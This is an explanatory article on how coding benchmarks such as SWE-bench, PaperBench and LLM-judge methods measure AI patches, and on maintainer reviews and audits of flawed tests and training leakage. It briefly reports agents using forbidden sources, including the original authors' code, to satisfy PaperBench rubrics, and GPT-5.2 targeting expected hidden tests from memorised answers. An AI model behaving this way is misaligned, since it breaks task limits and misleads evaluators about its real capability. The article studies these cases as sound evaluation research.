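The top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. GPT-5 scored 23.3%, the highest of the first results published in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Sources disagree about which of Anthropic's June 2026 models scored 80.3%. R&D World attributes the score to Mythos 5 and gives Fable 5 80.0%, while The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes it to Fable 5. The two models share a base model.

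Models improved a great deal in those months, but the two figures come from different conditions. The early runs stopped an agent after 50 turns or $2 of spending. With no spending limit, the same models did much better:

| Model | With the $2 limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

The 23.3% score came from GPT-5 at its medium setting, so about 18 of the 57 points come from more reasoning and a larger budget rather than from a newer model.

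Scores also depend on the harness. CAIS measured GPT-5.4 at 50.5% with a simple command-line harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's own, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Scale Labs runs the models itself for the leaderboard in *SWE-Bench Pro*, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score, 61.5%. That leaderboard does not include the Anthropic models behind the 80.3% figure.

### One developer's tests as a standard for every patch

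A developer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that the fix works and to catch later changes that would undo it. These tests can rely on any function name or error message the developer has just chosen, because the code they check is in the same pull request. To pass them, someone who solves the problem later without seeing that code has to match names and messages they were never given. OpenAI says in its 2026 analysis that such tests validate one specific change and do not define a standard independent of the implementation.

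SWE-bench's construction does not correct for this. It runs the tests on two versions of the project, the old code and the reference solution. This shows that the tests distinguish between those two versions, but not that a different correct patch would pass or a different wrong one would fail.

It is uncertain how often the tests reject valid patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found in a small check that they did so for only one of 27 SWE-bench Verified issues. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found flawed tests in many of the tasks that models often failed.

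SWE-bench Verified deals with the problem by discarding tasks, which favours small bugs with one obvious repair. SWE-Bench Pro keeps more complicated tasks and gives the model more information about what the tests check. People rewrite each problem description, add a list of requirements and, where necessary, specify the names and locations of new functions. For example, one task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements identify the existing list that must contain the entry "google_books" and give the name and file of a new function.

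Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. That probably explains much of it, but the requirements also describe what the feature should do, so some patches written without them may simply have been wrong.

In the Open Library task, the requirements settle part of the design before the model starts, although Deng and colleagues say that the requirements describe behaviour and do not prescribe an implementation. To grade longer tasks fairly, SWE-Bench Pro therefore gives up some of the freedom that SWE-bench introduced. The extra instructions also don't help catch wrong patches that pass the tests, such as patch C in the logging example.

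Deng and colleagues list the benchmark's dependence on one test suite as a limitation, because a correct solution may fail the original tests. They write that an eval would ideally have checks that could verify any valid solution. For future work, they suggest rubrics and assessments of code quality, security and maintainability.

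## Rubrics and model judges enter, 2023 to 2025

Researchers had been using language models to grade open-ended work for about two years when *SWE-Bench Pro* suggested rubrics in 2025. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025, up to August. In 27 of the 42, the model graded generated code.

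### Ratings, comparisons and criteria

A judge's prompt contains the task, the work to grade and the grading instructions, and the judge replies with a verdict and often an explanation. For the logging function, the instructions could take any of these forms:

- A rating: how good is patch C on a scale from 0 to 4?
- A comparison: which is better, patch B or patch C?
- A criterion: do two messages in succession both appear in the file?

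A rating takes one call to the judge for each patch, but the prompt has to explain what separates a 2 from a 3, and another judge may use the scale differently. Comparing two patches avoids the scale, but comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 comparisons per task. A criterion is narrower and has a yes-or-no answer, but someone has to write it. The prompt can also include a reference solution, though this may lead the judge to penalize other correct solutions.

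### MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested how well judges match human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 questions for chatbots, each with a follow-up, and ten of them concern coding. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then looked at pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. These are the rates of agreement for the opening questions:

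| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% | 66% |
| Two humans | 81% | 63% |
| Two random choices | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure excludes every comparison in which either judge declared a tie, which removes 484 of 1,343 votes, probably including many of the difficult ones. Agreement was about 70% when the models being compared were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was much better.

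To test whether the order of the answers mattered, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each judge model the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the answers were so similar that a person might not be able to tell them apart either. To reduce the effect of order, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

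Length misled some judges even more. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded version before the original list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

Judges also had trouble with questions that have a right answer. On ten maths problems, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to six. Errors fell to three when GPT-4 solved the problem without seeing the chatbots' answers and was then given its own solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems by itself, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

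These percentages describe models from 2023. Grading one answer at a time avoids the problem of order, but a judge can still reward length.

### Early judges of code

*ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rate programs from 0 to 4 for either usefulness or correctness. The prompt tells the model to identify what the task requires and check whether the code covers it before assigning a score. Nobody has to write tests or run the code, and a reference solution is optional.

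Zhuo checked the ratings with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order the same outputs. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the Python one-liners that developers had graded for *Out of the BLEU*, ICE-Score reached 0.556, which means it ordered about 78% of pairs the same way as the developers. BLEU reached 0.439 and CodeBLEU 0.292.

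ICE-Score did worse at predicting whether programs passed their tests. On HumanEval tasks in four languages, its average tau was 0.336, which means it put about two thirds of pairs in the right order. CodeBLEU's average was 0.253. The model judge was therefore better than comparing text, but too inaccurate to be a good replacement for running the code.

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, thought that asking for a score straight away was part of the problem. Their example is a function that should sort the letters in each word of a sentence. One program sorts the letters but never joins them back into words, one does nothing, and one is correct but looks very different from the reference solution.

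| Program | BLEU | ICE-Score with reference | ICE-Score without | CodeJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't rejoin the letters | 0.779 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 of 1 |
| Does nothing | 0.010 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Correct, written differently | 0.231 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |

The program that doesn't rejoin the letters crashes on every input, so it would fail a test just as the empty program would. A developer could repair it by adding one call, but half marks make sense only if the score should reflect how much work is left.

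CodeJudge has two methods. For a yes-or-no verdict, the judge first analyzes what the task requires and what the code does, then turns that analysis into a decision in response to a second prompt. For a graded score, the judge looks for eight kinds of fault, and a formula subtracts points according to their severity. An undefined function is fatal, a logical error is major, and an unhandled edge case is small. A missing import statement is negligible, even though it can stop a program from running. The list of faults resembles a rubric, but it is the same for every task.

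When GPT-3.5 judged programs with a reference solution in the prompt, its yes-or-no verdicts matched the test results for 80.6% of programs on HumanEval tasks and 68.3% on competition problems from APPS. Without the reference, the figures fell to 73.1% and 57.0%. Tong and Zhang examined 600 wrong verdicts, many of them on APPS. The judge had misinterpreted the code in 53% of them and misidentified the requirements in 26%. In the remaining 21%, it had penalized missing error handling, which the task often didn't need.

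*CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) found that models that solved a problem correctly could still misjudge other programs for the same problem. It tested the models of 2024, and studies from November 2025 onwards test much stronger judges.

### A rubric for each question

A general instruction such as "rate the correctness" leaves the judge to work out what correctness involves in each task. Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, tested whether it helps to write this down. They collected 230 Java programs by students:

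- 80 answers to a university exam in object-oriented programming, with seven methods to write and a maximum of 35 marks.
- 150 solutions to 25 algorithm exercises from a practice website. Each exercise had three correct solutions, a wrong one, one that was too slow and one that didn't compile.

For each question, a rubric divided the work into steps worth one or two marks, with no half marks. In one exam answer, a student tried to create a list with `new List<Player>()`, which Java doesn't allow. The human graders deducted the mark for creating the list and gave the other eight. The program would have failed every test in a test suite because it doesn't compile.

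The algorithm rubrics allowed for different solutions. For example, a student could check whether two words are anagrams by counting the letters in each or by sorting both words and comparing them, and each approach had its own steps in the rubric. The judge first identified the student's approach and then applied the matching part of the rubric.

The researchers combined the grades of several models by majority vote. They compared the question-specific rubrics with a general scale from 0 to 4, then sorted the marks into five bands and calculated Cohen's kappa between the models and the human graders:

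| Programs | General scale | Question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm exercises | 0.156 | 0.646 |
| Exam answers | 0.512 | 0.545 |

The rubric made a large difference on the algorithm exercises and hardly any on the exam. Pathak and colleagues point out that the judge also had a reference solution. The exam answers mostly resembled it, so the judge could grade them without a rubric, but the algorithm solutions varied much more.

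The human graders had used the same question-specific rubrics, so some of the gain may come from telling the judge how they divided the marks. That is still useful to a teacher who wants a model to apply an existing marking scheme, but it doesn't show that the scheme is good.

Another experiment on the exam answers compared giving the judge the whole rubric with giving it one criterion at a time. Kappa was 0.598 with the whole rubric in one prompt and 0.302 with a separate prompt for each criterion. With separate prompts, the judge gave on average 11.5 marks out of 35 less than the human graders, despite an instruction to be liberal. It tended to refuse a mark unless the code met the criterion completely. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but grading each criterion separately can make the marking too strict.

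### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench*, from April 2025, uses rubrics to grade much larger pieces of work. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write a repository that reproduces its experiments, without using the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and estimate that reproducing each one would take a human expert at least several days.

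The repository must include a script, reproduce.sh, that runs the experiments. After the agent finishes, the evaluation harness copies the repository to a fresh machine and runs the script there, so that numbers the agent merely typed into a file don't count as results. The agent decides how to organize everything else. Hidden tests like those in SWE-bench can't be written without knowing which functions to call, so a judge grades the repository with a rubric that the agent hasn't seen.

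Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the broad requirement to reproduce the paper's main contributions, which branches into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. These final requirements are the leaves. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper. There are three types:

- Code Development leaves ask whether the source code appears to implement something correctly.
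- Execution leaves ask whether a particular step ran when the harness started the script.
- Result Match leaves ask whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Matching a paper's results would be enough to reproduce it, but almost every agent would score near zero on a rubric with only Result Match leaves. Starace and colleagues added the other leaf types to give credit for progress towards a result.

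The judge marks each leaf 1 or 0. The score of every requirement above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

The weights reflect importance, not difficulty. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats an old one, and a small rubric for it has three leaves:

```
Reproduce the comparison
├── The new method works (weight 3)
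│   ├── The code implements it (weight 2): pass
│   └── The script trains a model with it (weight 1): fail
└── It beats the old method as reported (weight 2): fail
```

The upper branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67. The whole repository scores (3 × 0.67 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.40, or 40%, although it passes only one leaf in three. A leaf's share of the total score is the product of the shares along its path, which for the passing leaf is 2/3 × 3/5 = 0.40. Splitting that leaf into a hundred smaller ones would make the grading finer, but together they would still be worth 40%.

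In this example, one fault makes the submission fail two leaves, because without a trained model there is no result to compare. PaperBench's trees list earlier steps before later ones but don't record exactly which requirements depend on which.

### The papers' authors and the test of the judge

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues contacted the researchers behind 42 papers, and those behind 20 agreed to help. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and after several internal reviews one of the paper's authors checked it. The authors also clarified details missing from their papers, and the agents received these clarifications in an addendum. Unlike the developers whose tests SWE-bench uses, these researchers knew that the rubrics would be used to grade other people's code, and could say which details mattered and which an agent was free to change.

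Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours in early trials, so OpenAI used its model o3-mini as the judge. For each leaf of the rubric, the model receives the paper, some of the preceding criteria and the most relevant files. This costs about $66 per submission, compared with an estimated $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's time.

To test the judge, the researchers graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand and compared the judge's grades with their own. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. These scores treat the human grades as correct, so they don't account for human grading mistakes.

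The judge was much better at some leaves than others. Its F1 was 0.94 on Result Match, 0.82 on Execution and only 0.72 on Code Development, where it had to decide from reading whether code was correct. Unfortunately, that is where the agents earned nearly all their points:

| | Whole score | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
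| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, so the top result depended mostly on the verdicts the judge was most likely to get wrong. The human attempts came from people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one, and their scores are for 48 hours of work.

### What a rubric adds and what it costs

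A rubric shows where a model failed, which a single rating does not, even if it gives partial credit. A 2 out of 10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not have shown that it wrote plausible code but almost never reproduced a result. With a rubric, anyone who doubts the score can find the individual criteria that failed, read the judge's reasons and check them against the files. Researchers can also test the judge on each kind of verdict separately, which is how they found its weakness on Code Development.

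Partial credit can make an average score look better than the work being graded. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which applies weighted rubrics and a model judge to other sciences as well, therefore counts a paper as reproduced only if the score is above 0.9. By that standard, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reproduced 13 of 93 papers, according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026).

Writing the rubrics takes the most effort. Each one in PaperBench took several weeks from first reading to final approval, including many tens of hours of work, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write them well. The models of early 2025 could summarize a paper but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. Coarser rubrics might save some of this effort. In a trial on one submission, the researchers merged the lower branches of the rubric tree and had the judge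 score each merged part between 0 and 1. Grading cost a tenth as much and was only slightly less accurate, but the method worked badly in some other cases.

Rubrics can also miss problems that their criteria don't cover. In 10 of 646 runs, agents used forbidden sources such as the original authors' code. Copied code would satisfy a leaf criterion that requires the code to implement a method, so the researchers searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses, checked the matches by hand and set the scores for confirmed cases to zero. They could not rule out other loopholes.

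Even a complete list of criteria doesn't determine how much weight each one should get. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. In the three-leaf example, swapping the weights of the two main branches would lower the same repository's score from 40% to 27%.

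## Maintainers review patches that passed the tests, August 2025 to March 2026

Rubrics take a lot of work to write, so they are worth having only if tests miss much of what developers care about. METR examined this twice by comparing hidden tests with human code review. In a small comparison in August 2025, its researchers reviewed one model's patches themselves. In a larger study in March 2026, maintainers reviewed patches from five models.

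### Eighteen issues and one model

The August comparison began with two results that were hard to reconcile. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI tools (Becker, Rush et al., *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the same period, succeeded about half the time on test tasks that take a person an hour. METR suspected that automatic scoring explained part of the difference, because it leaves out work that is hard to test, such as documentation.

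METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from the trial's projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The model worked on each issue in a prepared copy of the repository, and the researchers ran the tests from the original developer's pull request. Its code passed all of these tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

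The researchers then read one patch for each of 15 issues and decided whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of these patches had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

| Defect | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
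| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were much more likely to work (first row), but they were not noticeably better in other ways.

One of the four patches that passed the tests adds a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The developer's tests were thorough, and the researchers considered the function correct. But the model did not use an existing function that counts such characters, added redundant type checks, and wrote inadequate tests and documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to repair the patch. Their average estimate was 26 minutes for the four passing patches and 42 minutes for all 15. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole job, so even an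 unfinished patch could have saved time, though the estimates are very rough.

None of the four passing patches was mergeable, but a sample of four is weak evidence about passing patches in general. If 40% of all passing patches were mergeable, there would still be a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that a sample of four contained none. The reviewers did not maintain either project, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. However, the prompt included an instruction to run the project's formatting checks, and three of the four patches still had formatting errors.

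### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers from projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, a Python testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed patches that Epoch AI had generated with five models and graded with the benchmark's hidden tests. The reference solutions average about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the August tasks.

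The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, in private copies of the old repositories. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly.

Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, for a small check on whether the tests wrongly rejected patches, and found that they did so for only one issue. METR therefore assumed in its main analysis that a maintainer would refuse every patch that failed the tests. The 31 were not a random sample, but correcting for the errors found in the check hardly changed the results.

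METR also resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). Most of the others apparently needed only small changes, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline for human patches. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, meaning maintainers accepted its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

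On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. After adjustment, the rejection rate for passing AI patches is about 42%, which METR rounds up to "roughly half".

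The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could come from the patches or from a stricter maintainer. Maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

### What dividing by 68% assumes

The adjusted rate is easy to interpret as a comparison with human patches. It needs stronger assumptions as an estimate of how many AI patches were really good enough to merge. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect medical test to estimate how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction:

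true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For code review, sensitivity is the chance that a maintainer accepts a good patch, and specificity is the chance that a maintainer rejects a bad one. Dividing by 0.68 is the same as using this formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. This assumes that all 47 human patches were good, that maintainers never accept a bad patch, and that they accept good AI patches as often as good human ones.

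Maintainers probably accept some bad patches. If they reviewed every patch and accepted 10% of the bad ones, an observed acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 41% instead of 50%. But in METR's study such mistakes could affect only the patches that had passed the tests, so the average adjusted rate would fall from about 33% to 29%, and the gap would grow from 24 points to 28.

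Some of the human patches were old, and a maintainer could reasonably refuse code today that the project once accepted. If any were refused for that reason, the maintainers made fewer mistakes than one would infer from the 68%, and the division gives the models too much credit.

But maintainers may be more likely to reject a good AI patch than a good human one. The human patches had already satisfied a reviewer, while a mergeable AI patch may only just be good enough. A maintainer might also recognize a patch from their own project and accept it for that reason, or notice an AI model's style and look harder for faults. If maintainers accepted only half of the good AI patches, an observed acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to 68% of the patches being good. Edwards and colleagues point out that the correction works only if the error rates from the validation sample also apply to the main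 study, but METR measured those rates only on human patches.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 47 runs from about 54% to 80%, and using those values as the baseline would give gaps of about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to model judges and calculates confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the baseline.

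Still, reviewer noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Noise would explain all of it only if maintainers rejected about 61% of good AI patches, almost twice the rate at which they rejected human ones. When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the gap was still 23.8 points before any adjustment.

### Reasons for refusing a patch

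Maintainers put most rejected patches into one of three categories: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The last category covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not fix the issue. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many more of Opus 4's failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

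Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, thinks refusals over code quality are partly a matter of the maintainer's opinion. He told LeadDev, in *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), that refusals may also be a sign that a project has too few tests. The 68% baseline supports his first point. His second point applies to the patches that didn't fix the issue, since another test could have caught at least some of them. But more tests of behaviour would not catch code that works but is needlessly long.

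The distinction between the categories may also be less reliable than it looks. Maintainers could not use the project's automatic checks, so they judged whether a patch behaved correctly largely by reading the code. They may have seen faults that were not there, or missed real ones because METR had told them the patches passed an automated grader.

### Whether the gap is widening

METR found that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. When only models that were the best available at release are included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened for Sphinx and pytest but narrowed for scikit-learn. METR treats this as weak evidence, which seems right.

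The gap could widen simply because more patches passed, even if passing patches were not getting worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 passing patches in the study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63. If 42% of passing patches fell short for both models, the gap would be about 13 points for the older model and 28 for the newer one.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about the study, argues that acceptance rates had not improved since early 2025. It predicts each model's rate from the rates of the others. A flat line did better than a rising one, with squared errors of 0.0100 and 0.0129, or typical errors of about 10 and 11 percentage points. With five models, such a small difference is very weak evidence about the trend. Commenters on the post's LessWrong copy objected that the sample mixes flagship models with smaller ones and ends before Claude Opus 4.5.

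METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
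| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about sixfold. The figures are unstable because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are similar in length, and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. The maintainers' column also appears to use unadjusted decisions, which would make even a human developer's time horizon look shorter than it is.

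Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, argued that such gaps close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, a sixfold increase takes about eight to sixteen months. The test-based time horizon would also have grown by then, so Becker is describing something closer to a delay than a gap that disappears.

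### First drafts and finished patches

The agents had one attempt at each issue and never saw a reviewer's comments. The human patches were finished versions, and their developers had usually been able to revise them before the merge. A fairer comparison would give the agents the maintainers' objections and let them try again.

Other conditions helped the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. In the August comparison, all four passing patches had inadequate tests. Maintainers applying their project's normal rules would probably have rejected more of the AI patches in March.

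The missing automatic checks could have affected the results in either direction. These checks normally catch formatting errors before a maintainer reads the patch, and an agent could fix such errors in seconds. Without the checks, a maintainer might reject a patch over a trivial error or overlook a serious one.

Results from live projects suggest that many AI-written patches are merged only after revision. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, followed 567 pull requests that developers had prepared with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Projects eventually merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were merged as submitted and another 38% after revision. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers a larger collection of 33,596 pull requests from several agents and reports that 71.48%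 were merged, but only 43.04% of those from GitHub's Copilot. These figures are compatible with METR's, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can discard bad results before anyone else sees them.

METR objects to reading a score of 60% as the share of real issues that an agent can resolve without further help. It explicitly does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. It also does not claim to compare AI and humans under equal conditions, or to show that benchmarks are uninformative or useless for comparing models.

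The percentages are now out of date. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, well before Claude Mythos 5, which scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. A model with that score fails few tests, so readers can learn more about its remaining weaknesses from a maintainer's opinion of its passing patches than from the score.

### From passing tests to being accepted

Two weeks before METR published the March study, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because some tests were flawed and models had seen some of the answers in training. Better tests and new tasks could fix both problems. Better tests could also catch some of the faulty patches that METR's maintainers rejected, though not the ones that worked but were badly written.

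METR's result therefore concerns validity more than the quality of particular tests. Jimenez and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that code could pass the tests without being usable, but before these studies that was mostly a plausible suspicion. METR measured the difference by having maintainers, who decide what goes into the projects, review the patches.

However, maintainers can't review every patch in a routine eval. Testing the study's five models on only 95 issues required 265 reviews of passing patches, and each new model would require dozens more, while hidden tests cost almost nothing to rerun. Maintainers also refused almost a third of the human patches, which shows that a single maintainer's verdict is a noisy grade.

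A rubric reduces both problems. Maintainers can decide once, before seeing any model's work, which faults would stop them from merging a patch for a particular issue. Tests and model judges can then apply the same criteria to every patch. FrontierCode took this approach in June 2026.

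## Audits find faults in the hidden tests, February to July 2026

The maintainers in METR's study mostly judged patches that the tests had accepted. In 2026 OpenAI also looked for good patches that the tests had rejected. It audited SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-Bench Pro in July, and each time it withdrew its support for the benchmark.

### The problems that o3 kept failing

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems (27.6%) that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these problems, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

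The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check functions that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

An example of the first fault comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. One of its tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code that give a variable's type. For a class containing `a: str = None`, the user would like to see something like `a : String` in the diagram. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name:

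```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions get_annotation. If an agent gives its helper another name, or manages without one, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, so the patch scores zero even if the diagram is perfect. SWE-bench's designers had tried to remove tests that depend on names that don't exist yet, but they evidently missed this one, as did the three reviewers in 2024.

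The second fault appears in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The function nthroot_mod solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, and the issue describes how it misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the first issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

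The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not review the other 362. o3's steady success on them shows that their tests accept at least some ordinary solutions, but the tests could also accept wrong ones, and an audit that starts from a model's failures is poorly suited to finding such errors. METR's small check found few wrong rejections, but that doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong.

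### Answers the models had already seen

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and that it would implement the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

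To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 knew the reference solution and had 15 turns to coax details out of each model, changing its approach as it went. One judge model labelled how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions:

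- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about skipping a database query when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a comment from the old code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It described the problem, a username check that allowed a line break at the end, and wrote out the corrected pattern.

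The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model could not have worked out the answer from the prompt. But these are selected examples, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model remembered.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models for leakage by revealing each issue piece by piece, without the repository. Human experts then looked for details in the output that the prompt had not yet supplied. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more reliable because the higher one also counts naming the right file, which a model trained on a lot of Django code might do without having been trained on the task itself.

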